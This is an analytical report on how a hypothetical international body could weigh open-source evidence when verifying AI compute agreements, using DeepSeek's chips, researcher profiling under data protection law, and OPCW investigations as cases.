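Readers don't necessarily interpret probability terms as defined. David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from the UN climate panel, which uses a similar scale. Participants tended to read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, but came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the words. A verification body should therefore print the range every time it uses a term, since few readers will look it up in an annex.

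Probability words also tend to disappear when other people summarise a finding. In its 2025 report, the House committee considered it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully copied the abilities of American models. On the day of publication, the committee's Democratic members wrote "likely" in their press release, and the Republican majority used no probability word.

### Confidence

Probability is how likely a statement is to be true, while confidence is how good the basis for that probability is, and therefore how easily new evidence could change it. An analyst can put the chance of heads on a fair coin at 50% with high confidence. She might also give a 50% probability to a claim about a data center she first heard of that morning, but a single satellite image could move that estimate to 5% or 95%.

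The UK government rates confidence as high, moderate or low. Its analysts consider the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or fast-changing the subject is. They also state what is causing the uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

ODNI tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For example, "We have high confidence that DeepSeek probably has H100s" is hard to interpret. ODNI does not define its confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, reports that agencies have used them inconsistently.

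### Comparing explanations

ODNI also requires analysts to consider alternative explanations. One common method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst lists the possible explanations and judges how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them, even if it looks strong.

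The table applies the method to whether DeepSeek trained V3 only on H800s, mostly using evidence from Allen's testimony.

| Evidence | If it used only H800s | If it also used H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek said that it used H800s | Expected | Also expected, since admitting to H100s would mean admitting to a breach of US law |
| V3's design saves on communication between chips, the H800's weak point | Expected | Possible, but less necessary |
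| Smugglers were moving H100s into China on a large scale by early 2024 | Possible | Expected |
| V3's published files match the Hopper generation | Expected | Expected |

DeepSeek's own statement is nearly useless for this question. The design is the best evidence, and it favours the company's account. Allen concludes from it that DeepSeek probably has many H800s and that someone could train a model as good as V3 on them alone, but he does not think it shows that the company has no H100s.

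Heuer's method has done less well in experiments than its popularity suggests. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami trained some of a group of 50 intelligence analysts in the method, then gave all 50 a problem with a known answer. The untrained analysts were slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100% and then combining the analysts' answers cut the average error by 61%. One experiment with an artificial task doesn't settle the matter, but a verification body could easily ask several analysts for separate estimates before they discuss a case. The matrix would still be worth keeping as a record of what they considered.

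### One finding, written up

On November 12, 2026, Unemployment Labs published a different kind of evidence about DeepSeek's chips. Developers start training from a large set of random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called a seed. These numbers depend partly on the chip, and traces of them remain in the finished model. The researchers searched roughly 6 trillion combinations for ones that reproduced those traces. V3 matched Hopper chips, though the method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100. Both versions of V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, matched Blackwell chips.

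The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For the smaller version, V4-Flash, the researchers also reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips and ruled out the only alternative they had identified, specially configured AMD hardware.

A verification body might record its finding about V4-Flash like this.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did DeepSeek use Blackwell chips for most of V4-Flash's training? |
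| Sources | (a) Unemployment Labs' analysis of the published model. (b) A US official's statement of February 23, 2026. (c) Press reports of December 2025. |
| Independence | (a) does not rely on the others. (b) and (c) may share an origin and count as one. News coverage of (a) counts for nothing extra. |
| Assumptions | The chips that generated the starting numbers also did most of the training. The official's "latest" model was V4. |
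| Alternatives | DeepSeek began on Blackwells and moved to other chips, such as Huawei's. The fingerprint method has an undiscovered flaw. |
| Judgement | It is very likely (80–95%) that Blackwells did most of the training. |
| Confidence | Moderate. The physical evidence is strong, but it comes from one team and concerns the start of training. |
| What would change it | DeepSeek's training logs, a failed attempt to repeat the analysis, or a model from other hardware that gives a Blackwell match. |
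| Not established | Where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them, and whether anyone broke the law. |

Another analyst might worry more about a switch to Huawei chips and rate the conclusion only "likely". The two could then debate one stated assumption instead of DeepSeek in general.

The last entry in the table is there to keep readers from inferring too much from the finding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reports that US officials feared a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms acquire the chips through overseas subsidiaries. If DeepSeek got access that way, the finding about training would still hold, but an accusation of smuggling might be wrong.

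### From a probability to a finding

UN commissions of inquiry usually apply the standard "reasonable grounds to believe". They have typically explained that it is met when a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, would lead an ordinarily prudent person to believe that something happened. The standard has no official probability threshold, so two commissioners could agree that an event was 65% likely and still disagree about whether there were reasonable grounds to believe it happened.

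The finding about V4-Flash would probably meet this standard, because physical evidence and a separate allegation both support it. A finding that DeepSeek had smuggled the chips would probably not meet it, because the public evidence of how DeepSeek got them comes from unnamed people who may share a source.

A verification body could avoid some arguments by deciding in advance how probable a breach must be before it can take each action. It might need only a "roughly even chance" to ask a government for records, but "very likely" with at least moderate confidence to declare a breach. Analysts would then know what their choice of word would trigger and might be tempted to adjust it, so the people who estimate the probability should not also decide how to respond.

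### Keeping a log, including of AI tools

The Berkeley Protocol's report format covers methods and gaps in the evidence. A log should also show how a judgement changed. ODNI requires analysts to explain when a major judgement differs from an earlier one. For V4-Flash, the log might show "likely" in March 2026 and "very likely" in November, with the fingerprint study as the reason for the change. The old entry should stay readable, because a government is entitled to ask what the body believed when it sent its first question.

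Analysts also need to keep the reasoning behind a chart. The College of Policing, which sets guidance for police in England and Wales, advises those who deliver an infographic to keep the research that does not appear on it, in case someone asks questions later.

Analysts increasingly use AI tools to search, translate and check claims, and these tools can be right for a wrong reason. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes an AI fact-checker that examined a statement that V3 had cost about $5.6 million and used "2,788M" GPU hours. The tool rejected the statement because the number of hours was a thousand times too high, which would have meant running 2,048 chips for about 155 years. A human reviewer had marked the statement as right, but the final reviewer sided with the tool.

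But the tool had also claimed that the $5.6 million was an outside estimate that did not appear in DeepSeek's paper, which in fact reports $5.576 million. The final reviewer's published explanation does not mention this error. If a body had logged only the verdict, "wrong", nobody could have found the mistake later, and an analyst who reused the tool's explanation might have removed a real disclosure from the file.

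The log should include everything in a translation record, plus the exact instructions given to the tool and its full answer with reasons. It should also name the person who checked the answer against the original sources and list their corrections. Running the tool again may produce a different answer, so the saved output is the only reliable record of what the analyst saw.

AI tools can also produce circular reporting. Two AI systems asked about DeepSeek's chips may both answer 50,000 because both have processed *DeepSeek Debates* or online articles that repeat it. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* reports that decision-makers were more willing to trust AI-assisted findings when non-AI sources supported them. That is sensible only if the AI system had not drawn on those same sources, which an analyst could check in the log.

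## Personal data about AI researchers

A body investigating how DeepSeek builds its models could study its staff as well as its chips. DeepSeek's papers list many authors, and anyone can try to look up where they studied and worked. Zegart and Johnston (2025) did this for the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*.

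One study searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications, for 223 names from five DeepSeek papers. It found profiles for 211 people and past or present institutions for 201. Its scripts collected each person's publications, citation counts and institutions as far back as 1989, then arranged the institutions into a career path.

Of the 201 authors, 111 had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train leading AI researchers without American universities. They also found that the average author had published 61 works, and cited the authors' academic records to dispute press accounts that the team was inexperienced.

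Besides totals, the paper lists the 31 people who worked on all five papers and describes the careers of more than two dozen named people, sometimes country by country. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and their 356 authors. The main result barely changed. Of the 271 people with known affiliations, 145 had only Chinese ones. The other 85 authors, or 24%, had no known affiliation, compared with about 10% in the original study.

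### Whose career is it?

Zegart and Johnston excluded people who had no OpenAlex profile and reconciled two versions of one paper's author list. They don't describe checking that each profile belonged to the DeepSeek author rather than to someone else with the same name. This is a serious gap because Chinese names lose their characters and tones when written in Latin letters, so many different names are spelled the same.

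Zegart and Johnston appear to be wrong in listing DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. ChinaTalk's translation of a 2024 interview describes his background as entirely local, and College Towns' *Where did the DeepSeek team study* reports that both his degrees are from Zhejiang University. OpenAlex has probably mixed his record with that of someone with the same name.

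The study's list of American institutions has other odd entries, including several hospitals, a fuel-cell manufacturer, Creative Commons (which writes copyright licences) and ORCID (which issues identity numbers to researchers). A DeepSeek author could have worked at any of these, but OpenAlex may instead have attached the wrong person or misread text in a paper.

In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) tested OpenAlex on 900 researchers each from China, the United States and Europe. They found that its precision, the share of papers in a profile that belong to that person, was "not high". They found three unrelated sets of institutions under one common Chinese name, probably from three people. They used a language model to build their reference lists, so those may also contain errors.

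These errors can misrepresent individuals without undermining conclusions about the group. Suppose that 20 of the 49 people with American affiliations had worked only in China, and the American affiliations belonged to namesakes. Correcting the errors would increase the China-only group from 111 to 131, or from 55% to 65%, which would strengthen Zegart and Johnston's main conclusion. Without the correction, the data would wrongly show that 20 people had worked in the United States. Merged profiles also inflate publication counts, which may help explain why the average author had 61 works and the median author only 24.

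Such mistakes can harm the people concerned. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports that it removed 6,191 wrong links between papers and 192 organisations on government watch lists. It warns that a false link can hold up a grant or trigger a foreign-influence review, and tells analysts never to treat a match as proof. An official body would therefore have to check each profile against the original papers, including their email addresses, co-authors and printed affiliations. It would also need to let people correct their records.

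### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person, with no general exception for information that is already public. An organisation based in the EU must follow it even if the people it studies live elsewhere, so an institute in Brussels would need a legal ground for keeping files on engineers in Hangzhou. A Californian university usually would not need one, unless it was monitoring people's behaviour within the EU.

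The GDPR has six legal grounds. Two of them, performing a contract and protecting someone's life, clearly do not fit this work.

| Ground | Could it support a file on AI researchers? |
|---|---|
| Consent | Rarely. Asking would reveal the inquiry, and an employee may not feel free to refuse or agree |
| Legal obligation | Only if a law required the body to collect the data |
| Public task | The best fit for an official body, but EU or national law must set out the task |
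| Legitimate interests | Open to a private institute that weighs its interests against the researchers'. Public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks |

Data revealing ethnic origin need a further justification under much stricter rules. These rules could easily apply to an analyst who sorted authors by whether their surnames looked Chinese.

Anyone who gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned must normally inform that person within a month. In 2019 Poland's data protection authority fined the company Bisnode about €220,000 for failing to do this. Bisnode had taken details of millions of people from public registers. It emailed those whose email addresses it had and put a notice on its website for the rest, because letters would have cost too much.

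The GDPR waives individual notice if it would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the work. A body that had researched the careers of 223 people could hardly claim that writing to them would take disproportionate effort. It would have a better argument if a letter would alert the company under investigation or endanger the recipient. It would then have to protect people in other ways, for example by publishing a general notice.

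Data protection law exempts journalists and academics from some of its rules. National laws must reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, so the exemptions differ between countries. Scientific researchers may also reuse data collected for another purpose and keep them longer, provided there are safeguards. An official body would have a weaker claim to these exemptions, because it would collect the data to decide whether somebody had broken an agreement.

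### The EU's digital omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on November 19, 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the draft, information would not count as personal for an organisation with no realistic means of identifying the people it describes. The draft also contained the GDPR's first express definition of scientific research, according to the law firm William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*.

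National governments have resisted both changes. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights group EDRi, reports that an early compromise text dropped them. By May 21, 2026, governments were working from a text that removed three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026) reports that the lawmaker drafting the European Parliament's position also opposed the new definition of personal data, and on July 1 criticised governments for still lacking consensus. The existing rules apply until the EU adopts a final text.

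The Commission's definition might have helped someone who received only coded records without the key, but it would not have helped a body that kept researchers' names and could therefore identify them.

### Chinese law and people inside China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, also covers organisations abroad that analyse or assess the behaviour of people in China. It allows reasonable use of lawfully published personal information, but requires consent if the use would significantly affect the person it describes. Publishing a finding that a named engineer worked on a secret project would probably have such an effect.

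The Data Security Law, also from 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An AI agreement would need to specify whether that restriction applies to its verification body.

China's Counter-Espionage Law poses the greatest danger. Since a revision in 2023, it has covered documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. An engineer in Hangzhou who tells a foreign investigator which team a colleague has joined therefore takes a much greater risk than the investigator. In March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five local employees.

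Without legal protection agreed with China, a verification body should not ask people there to confirm details about colleagues. This removes one of the best ways to correct mistaken identities, so the body would have to accept more gaps in its data.

### Platform terms and scraping

OpenAlex's data is free, but more recent career information is often on LinkedIn, which prohibits scraping (automated copying). The leading American case involved hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that scraping public pages probably did not break the main US anti-hacking law. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the company accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

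Terms of service may not bind someone who never logs in. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data from scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. A scraper that avoids liability in the United States can still break European law. In December 2024 the French regulator fined KASPR €240,000, partly for collecting the contact details of LinkedIn users who had limited who could see those details.

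### Rules for international organisations

An AI verification body might be an international organisation. These usually have legal immunity, so a researcher probably could not sue the body in a national court over a false entry about her, and would have to rely on the body's own rules for protection.

In 2018 a committee of UN agencies adopted ten principles on personal data. Under these principles, UN bodies should collect data for specified purposes, limit them to what is necessary, keep them accurate and delete them when the purpose no longer requires them. The principles are short and general, and they do not create an independent authority that individuals can complain to.

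People who think that Interpol, the international police organisation, holds wrong or improper information about them can apply to an independent commission, which can order the data's deletion. A verification body would have a practical reason to adopt strong data protection rules, because the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to international organisations. European institutes might be unable to share files with a body that protected personal data poorly.

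### What staff movements can reveal

The case for watching researchers has a precedent from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a bomb programme.

An AI developer might reveal secret work in the same way. If its researchers who had published on large training runs all stopped publishing, or moved to a subsidiary in a city with no declared data center, an inspector would have reason to ask why. Such staff are hard to replace, and the company cannot hide their earlier papers. But the signal is weaker than it was for Flyorov, because AI companies now keep much ordinary research secret for commercial reasons.

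China's travel restrictions make a researcher's absence from foreign conferences weaker evidence of secret work. According to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, Chinese agencies have begun requiring some AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. An engineer who stops attending foreign conferences may have joined a secret project or been refused permission to travel.

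The travel restrictions also show how exposure could harm researchers. Chinese officials choose whom to restrict by how important they judge each person to be to the country, not only by seniority or employer. By September 2026, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reports that a regulation in force since September 15 lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they break export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security.

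There is no evidence that the Hoover study influenced any of these decisions, and Chinese officials can easily find out who works at DeepSeek. A foreign report could still harm someone by presenting her as a key figure or by wrongly stating that she had a career in the United States.

People of Chinese origin in other countries risk being suspected because of their background. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to pursue economic espionage, and some of its cases concerned academics who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese ties. Prosecutors charged an MIT professor in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, acknowledging that it had created a harmful perception that officials treated people with ties to China differently. A verification body that examined only researchers with Chinese names would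 invite the same distrust and miss everyone else who worked on an undeclared project.

### Safeguards

A body can often get the useful part of this evidence without compiling careers. Suppose it suspects that a company is training models at an undeclared site in a particular city. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Write down the question.** "Is the company staffing a large training site in this city?" justifies collecting job locations and specialities. It does not justify collecting anyone's education, nationality or family details.
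2. **Start with material that names nobody.** Twenty advertisements for engineers to run large training clusters may answer the question, and the body can save them without holding personal data about the company's staff.
3. **Report on teams.** The body could publish that 12 of a team's 40 members had moved to the city. It should not publish such a figure for a team of three, because colleagues would immediately know who they were.
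4. **Restrict access.** Analysts should work with random codes, and someone outside the team should hold the key. Hashed names would be too easy to match against DeepSeek's published author lists.
5. **Set a deletion date.** The body might delete individual records a year after closing the question, unless a government disputes the finding. It can keep the totals and a description of its method.
6. **Have an outsider review the file.** The reviewer should ask whether the team could have used less personal data, and check a random sample of profiles against the original papers. If 3 profiles out of 20 contain another person's work, the team should recheck every profile before relying on the figures.

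Deleting records makes a finding harder to defend years later, so the Berkeley Protocol pairs data minimisation with preservation. These two aims conflict less for staff data than for most evidence, because learning that a team has moved would normally justify asking the company about a site. The verification body would then rely on other evidence to establish what was there.

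## What the cases share and what an AI verification body would need

An AI verification body could ask the same practical questions about author lists, satellite images and customs records, even though they have little in common as documents. The table gives the answers for one example from each of the ten cases.

| Case | What someone could fake or get wrong | What could vanish | Who could re-check it | What the finding rested on |
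|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Protocol: a saved web page | A copy edited before anyone logged it | The live page | Anyone who receives the log and the files | Agreement between source, file and content |
| ICC: the Al Hassan videos | The footage | Original files and witnesses' memories | The defence, with fewer resources | Places, metadata and similar videos that all fitted |
| Web archives: archive.today | The snapshot | The altered version, which the operator reversed | Anyone, through another archive | A copy held by Megalodon |
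| Images: Huawei's Horinger campus | Little, if the buyer orders from the operator | Events between two images | Anyone who buys the images | Cooling equipment and a reported occupancy rate |
| Altered images: MH17 | Dates, clouds and possibly launchers | The unedited originals | Anyone who buys the same scene | Grass and parked vehicles in other images |
| Chinese sources: the desert data centers | Plans, by exaggeration | The notices | Mainly reporters who kept copies | Documents that showed intentions |
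| Customs data: Shreya's servers | Descriptions of goods | Database entries | Other subscribers | Two vendors' records |
| Leaks: the DeepSeek transcript | The whole text | The audio | Investors who attended | Nothing conclusive yet |
| Reasoning: DeepSeek's chips | The company's account of its hardware | Anonymous sources' evidence | Anyone with the published model and enough computing power | Traces of Blackwell chips in the model |
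| Personal data: DeepSeek's staff | Careers, by mixing up namesakes | Online profiles | The researchers themselves | Automatically compiled profiles |

### What recurs

Outsiders who exposed a fake usually had a record that the suspected party did not control. That record had to exist already, because nobody can later photograph a yard as it looked in 2014 or save the original version of a page its owner has changed. Early capture and independent corroboration therefore tend to go together.

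The strong findings are the ones that others can repeat. A sceptic could order the satellite image that Bellingcat used for MH17, but could not repeat SemiAnalysis's count of DeepSeek's chips.

Misreading caused at least as much trouble as forgery. Headlines reported planned purchases of Nvidia chips as completed, readers confused Hopper chips with H100s, and a career database apparently placed DeepSeek's founder in the United States by mistake. A hash would not have prevented any of these errors. Ten cases chosen as examples cannot show how common each problem is, but they suggest that a body should not spend its whole budget on detecting fakes.

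### Where a criminal trial is a poor model

A criminal defendant may remain silent without the judges holding it against him. An AI verification body, however, would usually challenge a state or a company that owns the meters and access logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), notes that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That seems reasonable if the agreement obliges the party to answer. But a government may also refuse because a site holds military secrets, so the body should record the refusal as a breach of the duty to cooperate and investigate the suspected violation separately.

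The disputed fact is also often a quantity. Suppose an agreement capped the computing power at any one site. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger campus has 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If the errors are roughly lognormal (equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor), the interval implies the following chances.

| Hypothetical cap | Chance that the campus exceeds it |
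|---|---|
| 25,000 H100e | Over 99% |
| 50,000 H100e | 80–88% |
| 100,000 H100e | 21–31% |

The spread of 0.415 is the logarithm of 141,000 ÷ 36,000, divided by 3.29, the number of standard deviations in a 90% interval. The table gives ranges because the distribution could be centred on 81,000 or on the interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 71,000. The number diplomats chose could therefore determine whether the same images support a finding of breach, an inspection or only a question.

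A verification body may also need to decide quickly. DeepSeek's figures imply that the main stage of V3's training took about 54 days, so a developer could complete a dozen such runs in a row during a two-year investigation.

Finally, there is much less open-source evidence about training than about buildings. Satellites can photograph a cooling tower, but a training run leaves few public traces until the developer releases the model, and many never do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also lists the unequal burden of proof for negative claims as a difficulty. Investigators can prove that a secret run took place with one good piece of evidence, but no number of unremarkable images would let them prove that there wasn't one.

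### How chemical weapons inspectors use open sources

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. When its fact-finders conclude that chemical weapons were used in Syria, its Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in 2019, identifies who used them. In the team's fifth report, the OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita on October 1, 2016, injuring 35 named people.

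The team collected open-source material alongside witness statements, laboratory results and satellite images. Its procedures include capturing and protecting online search results that bear directly on who was responsible. It keeps these results on a network with no outside connection, and nobody can alter or delete the system's log of user actions. The team checked videos and photographs using geolocation and metadata, and the nine outside experts it hired included a specialist in geolocation and open-source research.

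The team also tested the claim that someone had staged the attack. It considered four scenarios:

- someone released a real chemical but planted a cylinder from an earlier strike;
- no attack took place, and people acted out their symptoms beside an empty cylinder;
- an aircraft delivered the chemical;
- someone delivered it another way.

It kept looking for signs of staging until its work was nearly finished and found no reliable ones. An AI verification body could test an owner's innocent explanation the same way, by writing down what it would expect to find if the explanation were true and then looking for it.

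Open sources were only part of the evidence. The OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017, and experts simulated more than 40,000 trajectories to work out how it had fallen. The OPCW says it bases its conclusions on how all the information fits together, not on any single item. An AI verification body would rarely have an object as informative as that cylinder unless it could enter the data center.

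Inspections can also test online material directly. According to Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019), OPCW fact-finders in Douma, Syria, collected their own samples with a full chain of custody and documented impact sites that already appeared in much of the online footage. Inspectors at Horinger could similarly count racks and compare their count with Epoch AI's estimate.

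The team cannot compel anyone to help. Syria never answered its June 2024 request, and Syrian officials handed over relevant documents only after the government fell that December. The team also has no authority to declare a state in breach of the Convention, because that decision belongs to the OPCW's political bodies. This separation between investigating and deciding on breaches is worth copying in an AI verification body.

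Even a careful report can cite a weak source. In a footnote, the OPCW's report cites a snapshot on archive.ph, one of archive.today's addresses, for Kafr Zeita's population in 2004. Four weeks after the OPCW issued the report, evidence emerged that archive.today had altered saved pages. The finding does not depend on the census figure, but a body that kept a list of its archived sources could have replaced the link in minutes.

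### What to adopt, adapt and leave out

| Practice | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capture on first sight, with SHA-256 hashes and an outside timestamp | Adopt | It is cheap, and nobody can do it later |
| An unaltered copy, working copies and a log of every step | Adopt | The dispute may come years afterwards |
| A column recording each source's origin | Adopt | It prevents one report from counting three times |
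| Disclosure of evidence that favours the accused | Adopt | A state will find it anyway and accuse the body of hiding it |
| The ICC's presumption that automatic records are reliable | Adapt | It suits records from a grid operator or chip maker, but not an owner's own meters |
| Giving the other side all the evidence | Adapt | A neutral examiner can see what leakers or licences prevent the body from sharing |
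| Data minimisation | Adapt | A body should keep routine pages about buildings for years, but delete personal data early |
| One standard of proof | Adapt | Questions, inspections and accusations carry different risks |
| Waiting until the end to rule on evidence | Leave out | The body acts long before it has a complete file |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Leave out | Nobody goes to prison, and secret training would rarely meet it |
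| Forensic software as a verdict | Leave out | Compression and ordinary processing can look like tampering |
| Proving which individual lied | Leave out | The body can reject a false image without knowing who altered it |

Adapting the disclosure rule is the most debatable decision. A state could reasonably object that it cannot defend itself against evidence it has never seen. A neutral examiner is a compromise that works only if the parties choose the examiner before any dispute begins.

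### How much evidence each step needs

A body risks two mistakes. It can act when there is no breach, at a cost F, or fail to act when there is one, at a cost M. If p is the probability of a breach, acting is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M).

A needless confidential question does little harm. If that harm is 1 unit and the harm of missing a breach is 19, the body should ask whenever the chance of a breach exceeds 5%. A needless inspection is more serious, and if it does as much harm as a missed breach, the threshold is 50%. A false public accusation might do four times as much harm as delaying a true one, since the body can keep investigating while it waits. That gives a threshold of 80%. These numbers are invented, and governments would argue about the real ones, but it is better to argue while drafting an agreement than during a crisis.

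| Step | Evidence | Documentation | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | One item that conflicts with a declaration; a breach need only be more than remotely possible | The capture, its hash and timestamp, and a page describing the discrepancy and possible innocent explanations | The party concerned, in confidence |
| Request an inspection | At least a roughly even chance of a breach, supported by two sources with different origins | The origin list, rival explanations, assumptions and the specific things inspectors should check | The party and the body's governing council |
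| Publish a finding | A breach is very likely, with at least moderate confidence, and the party has had time to reply | Everything above, plus the calculations, the log of changed judgements, an outside review and the party's reply | Everyone, apart from material that would expose a source |

If the owner could move the chips within days, failing to inspect now would do more harm, so M is higher. Tripling M lowers the threshold for an inspection from 50% to 25%. The body would have to record why it thought the chips might move, or it could treat every case as urgent.

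Each step adds to the documentation from the one before. An analyst who captures a page properly before asking a question doesn't have to reconstruct anything if the body later publishes. More demanding work, such as the outside review, begins only if the party's explanation doesn't resolve the case.

### What proposals for AI verification say

Since 2024, researchers have proposed many ways to verify an AI agreement, and most give open sources a supporting role. Baker and colleagues describe six main layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They call satellite images and open-source information "less robust" supplements, useful mainly alongside inspections of suspect sites. They add that signs of a forbidden AI system's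 use might appear only after the system had caused harm.

This ranking is fair for training runs but may underrate open sources for known buildings, where Epoch AI has already followed a campus from land clearing to the point where its fans were running. Baker and colleagues also expect the chip and sensor layers to remain vulnerable to evasion until research makes substantial progress, so for some years open sources could matter more than their label suggests.

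*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives remote sensing and customs data a larger role. It lists ten methods, five of which a country could use without the suspect's permission. It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. It also suggests a way to evade each method, such as putting a data center underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water.

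They are less careful about customs records. They write that a sudden surge in imports of advanced chips, far beyond what a region's declared sites need, would indicate non-compliance. This is too strong. Re-exports and different recording rules can produce large gaps between countries' trade records without any breach, as the trade between Malaysia and China shows, so a surge would only justify asking about the imports.

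Scher and Thiergart emphasise access instead. They think most technical methods need years of research, but that inspectors who can enter data centers, count chips and install cameras could often substitute for them. The report *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends special hardware in data centers and a jointly verified facility that could check sensitive data without revealing it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, adds audit trails that are hard to falsify and protection for whistleblowers, and cautions that companies' self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

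None of these proposals seems to set a standard of evidence for acting on what a verifier finds. Wasil and colleagues leave the handling of possible violations to future research. Baker and colleagues come closest. They propose responding to ambiguous findings first with requests for clarification, then with focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a precautionary shutdown of computing clusters, and finally partial penalties. But they do not specify how strong the evidence must be for each response, so a government could accept the whole series and still dispute whether a particular satellite image justified a focused investigation or a shutdown.

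### Does such a body exist?

As of early December 2026, no international body was responsible for checking limits on AI compute or training, and there was no public sign that governments were negotiating to create one. The closest process was between the United States and China, which agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

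On November 20, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody has announced what these would contain, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. The US treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* mentions no way of checking this. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI during the same trip.

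Several other efforts could be mistaken for verification:

- The White House accord with six technology companies commits them to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. A committee of each company's board should review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies choose their own auditors, and no foreign government takes part.
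- A World AI Cooperation organisation, which China proposed and will host, has 38 founding members. China was the first to approve its founding agreement. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes its focus as partnerships and helping countries in the Global South build capacity.
- In Geneva, 128 states agreed to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that they left open whether it would be binding. It would cover weapons, not data centers.

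Researchers are ahead of diplomats on verification. On November 24, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has both Chinese and Western contributors, set out ways to turn broad safety goals into claims that the two countries could check. The paper acknowledges that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that rivalry over chips and military uses leaves any talks vulnerable to concerns about access and verification.

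### Cost, delay, secrecy and uneven coverage

The first objection to these practices is their cost. The Kafr Zeita investigation covered more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. For Douma, the OPCW (2023) reviewed over 19,000 files, 66 statements and data on 70 samples. A verification body could not afford to treat every suspicious web page this way. It could reserve such effort for the few cases it intends to publish, because routine monitoring is much cheaper. Four high-resolution images a year of each of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's directory, at $2,000 per image, would cost about $690,000. Analysts' salaries would cost more, and so would the search for sites outside the directory.

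Delay is a more serious problem. The Kafr Zeita investigation began in March 2024, more than seven years after the attack, and ran until December 2025. The delay was partly because the team could not enter Syria for most of that time, which better paperwork would not have changed. Capturing a page and asking a question could take a day. For the gravest suspicions, an agreement could allow the precautionary shutdown that Baker and colleagues describe, though it would be very expensive for the owner if the suspicion were false.

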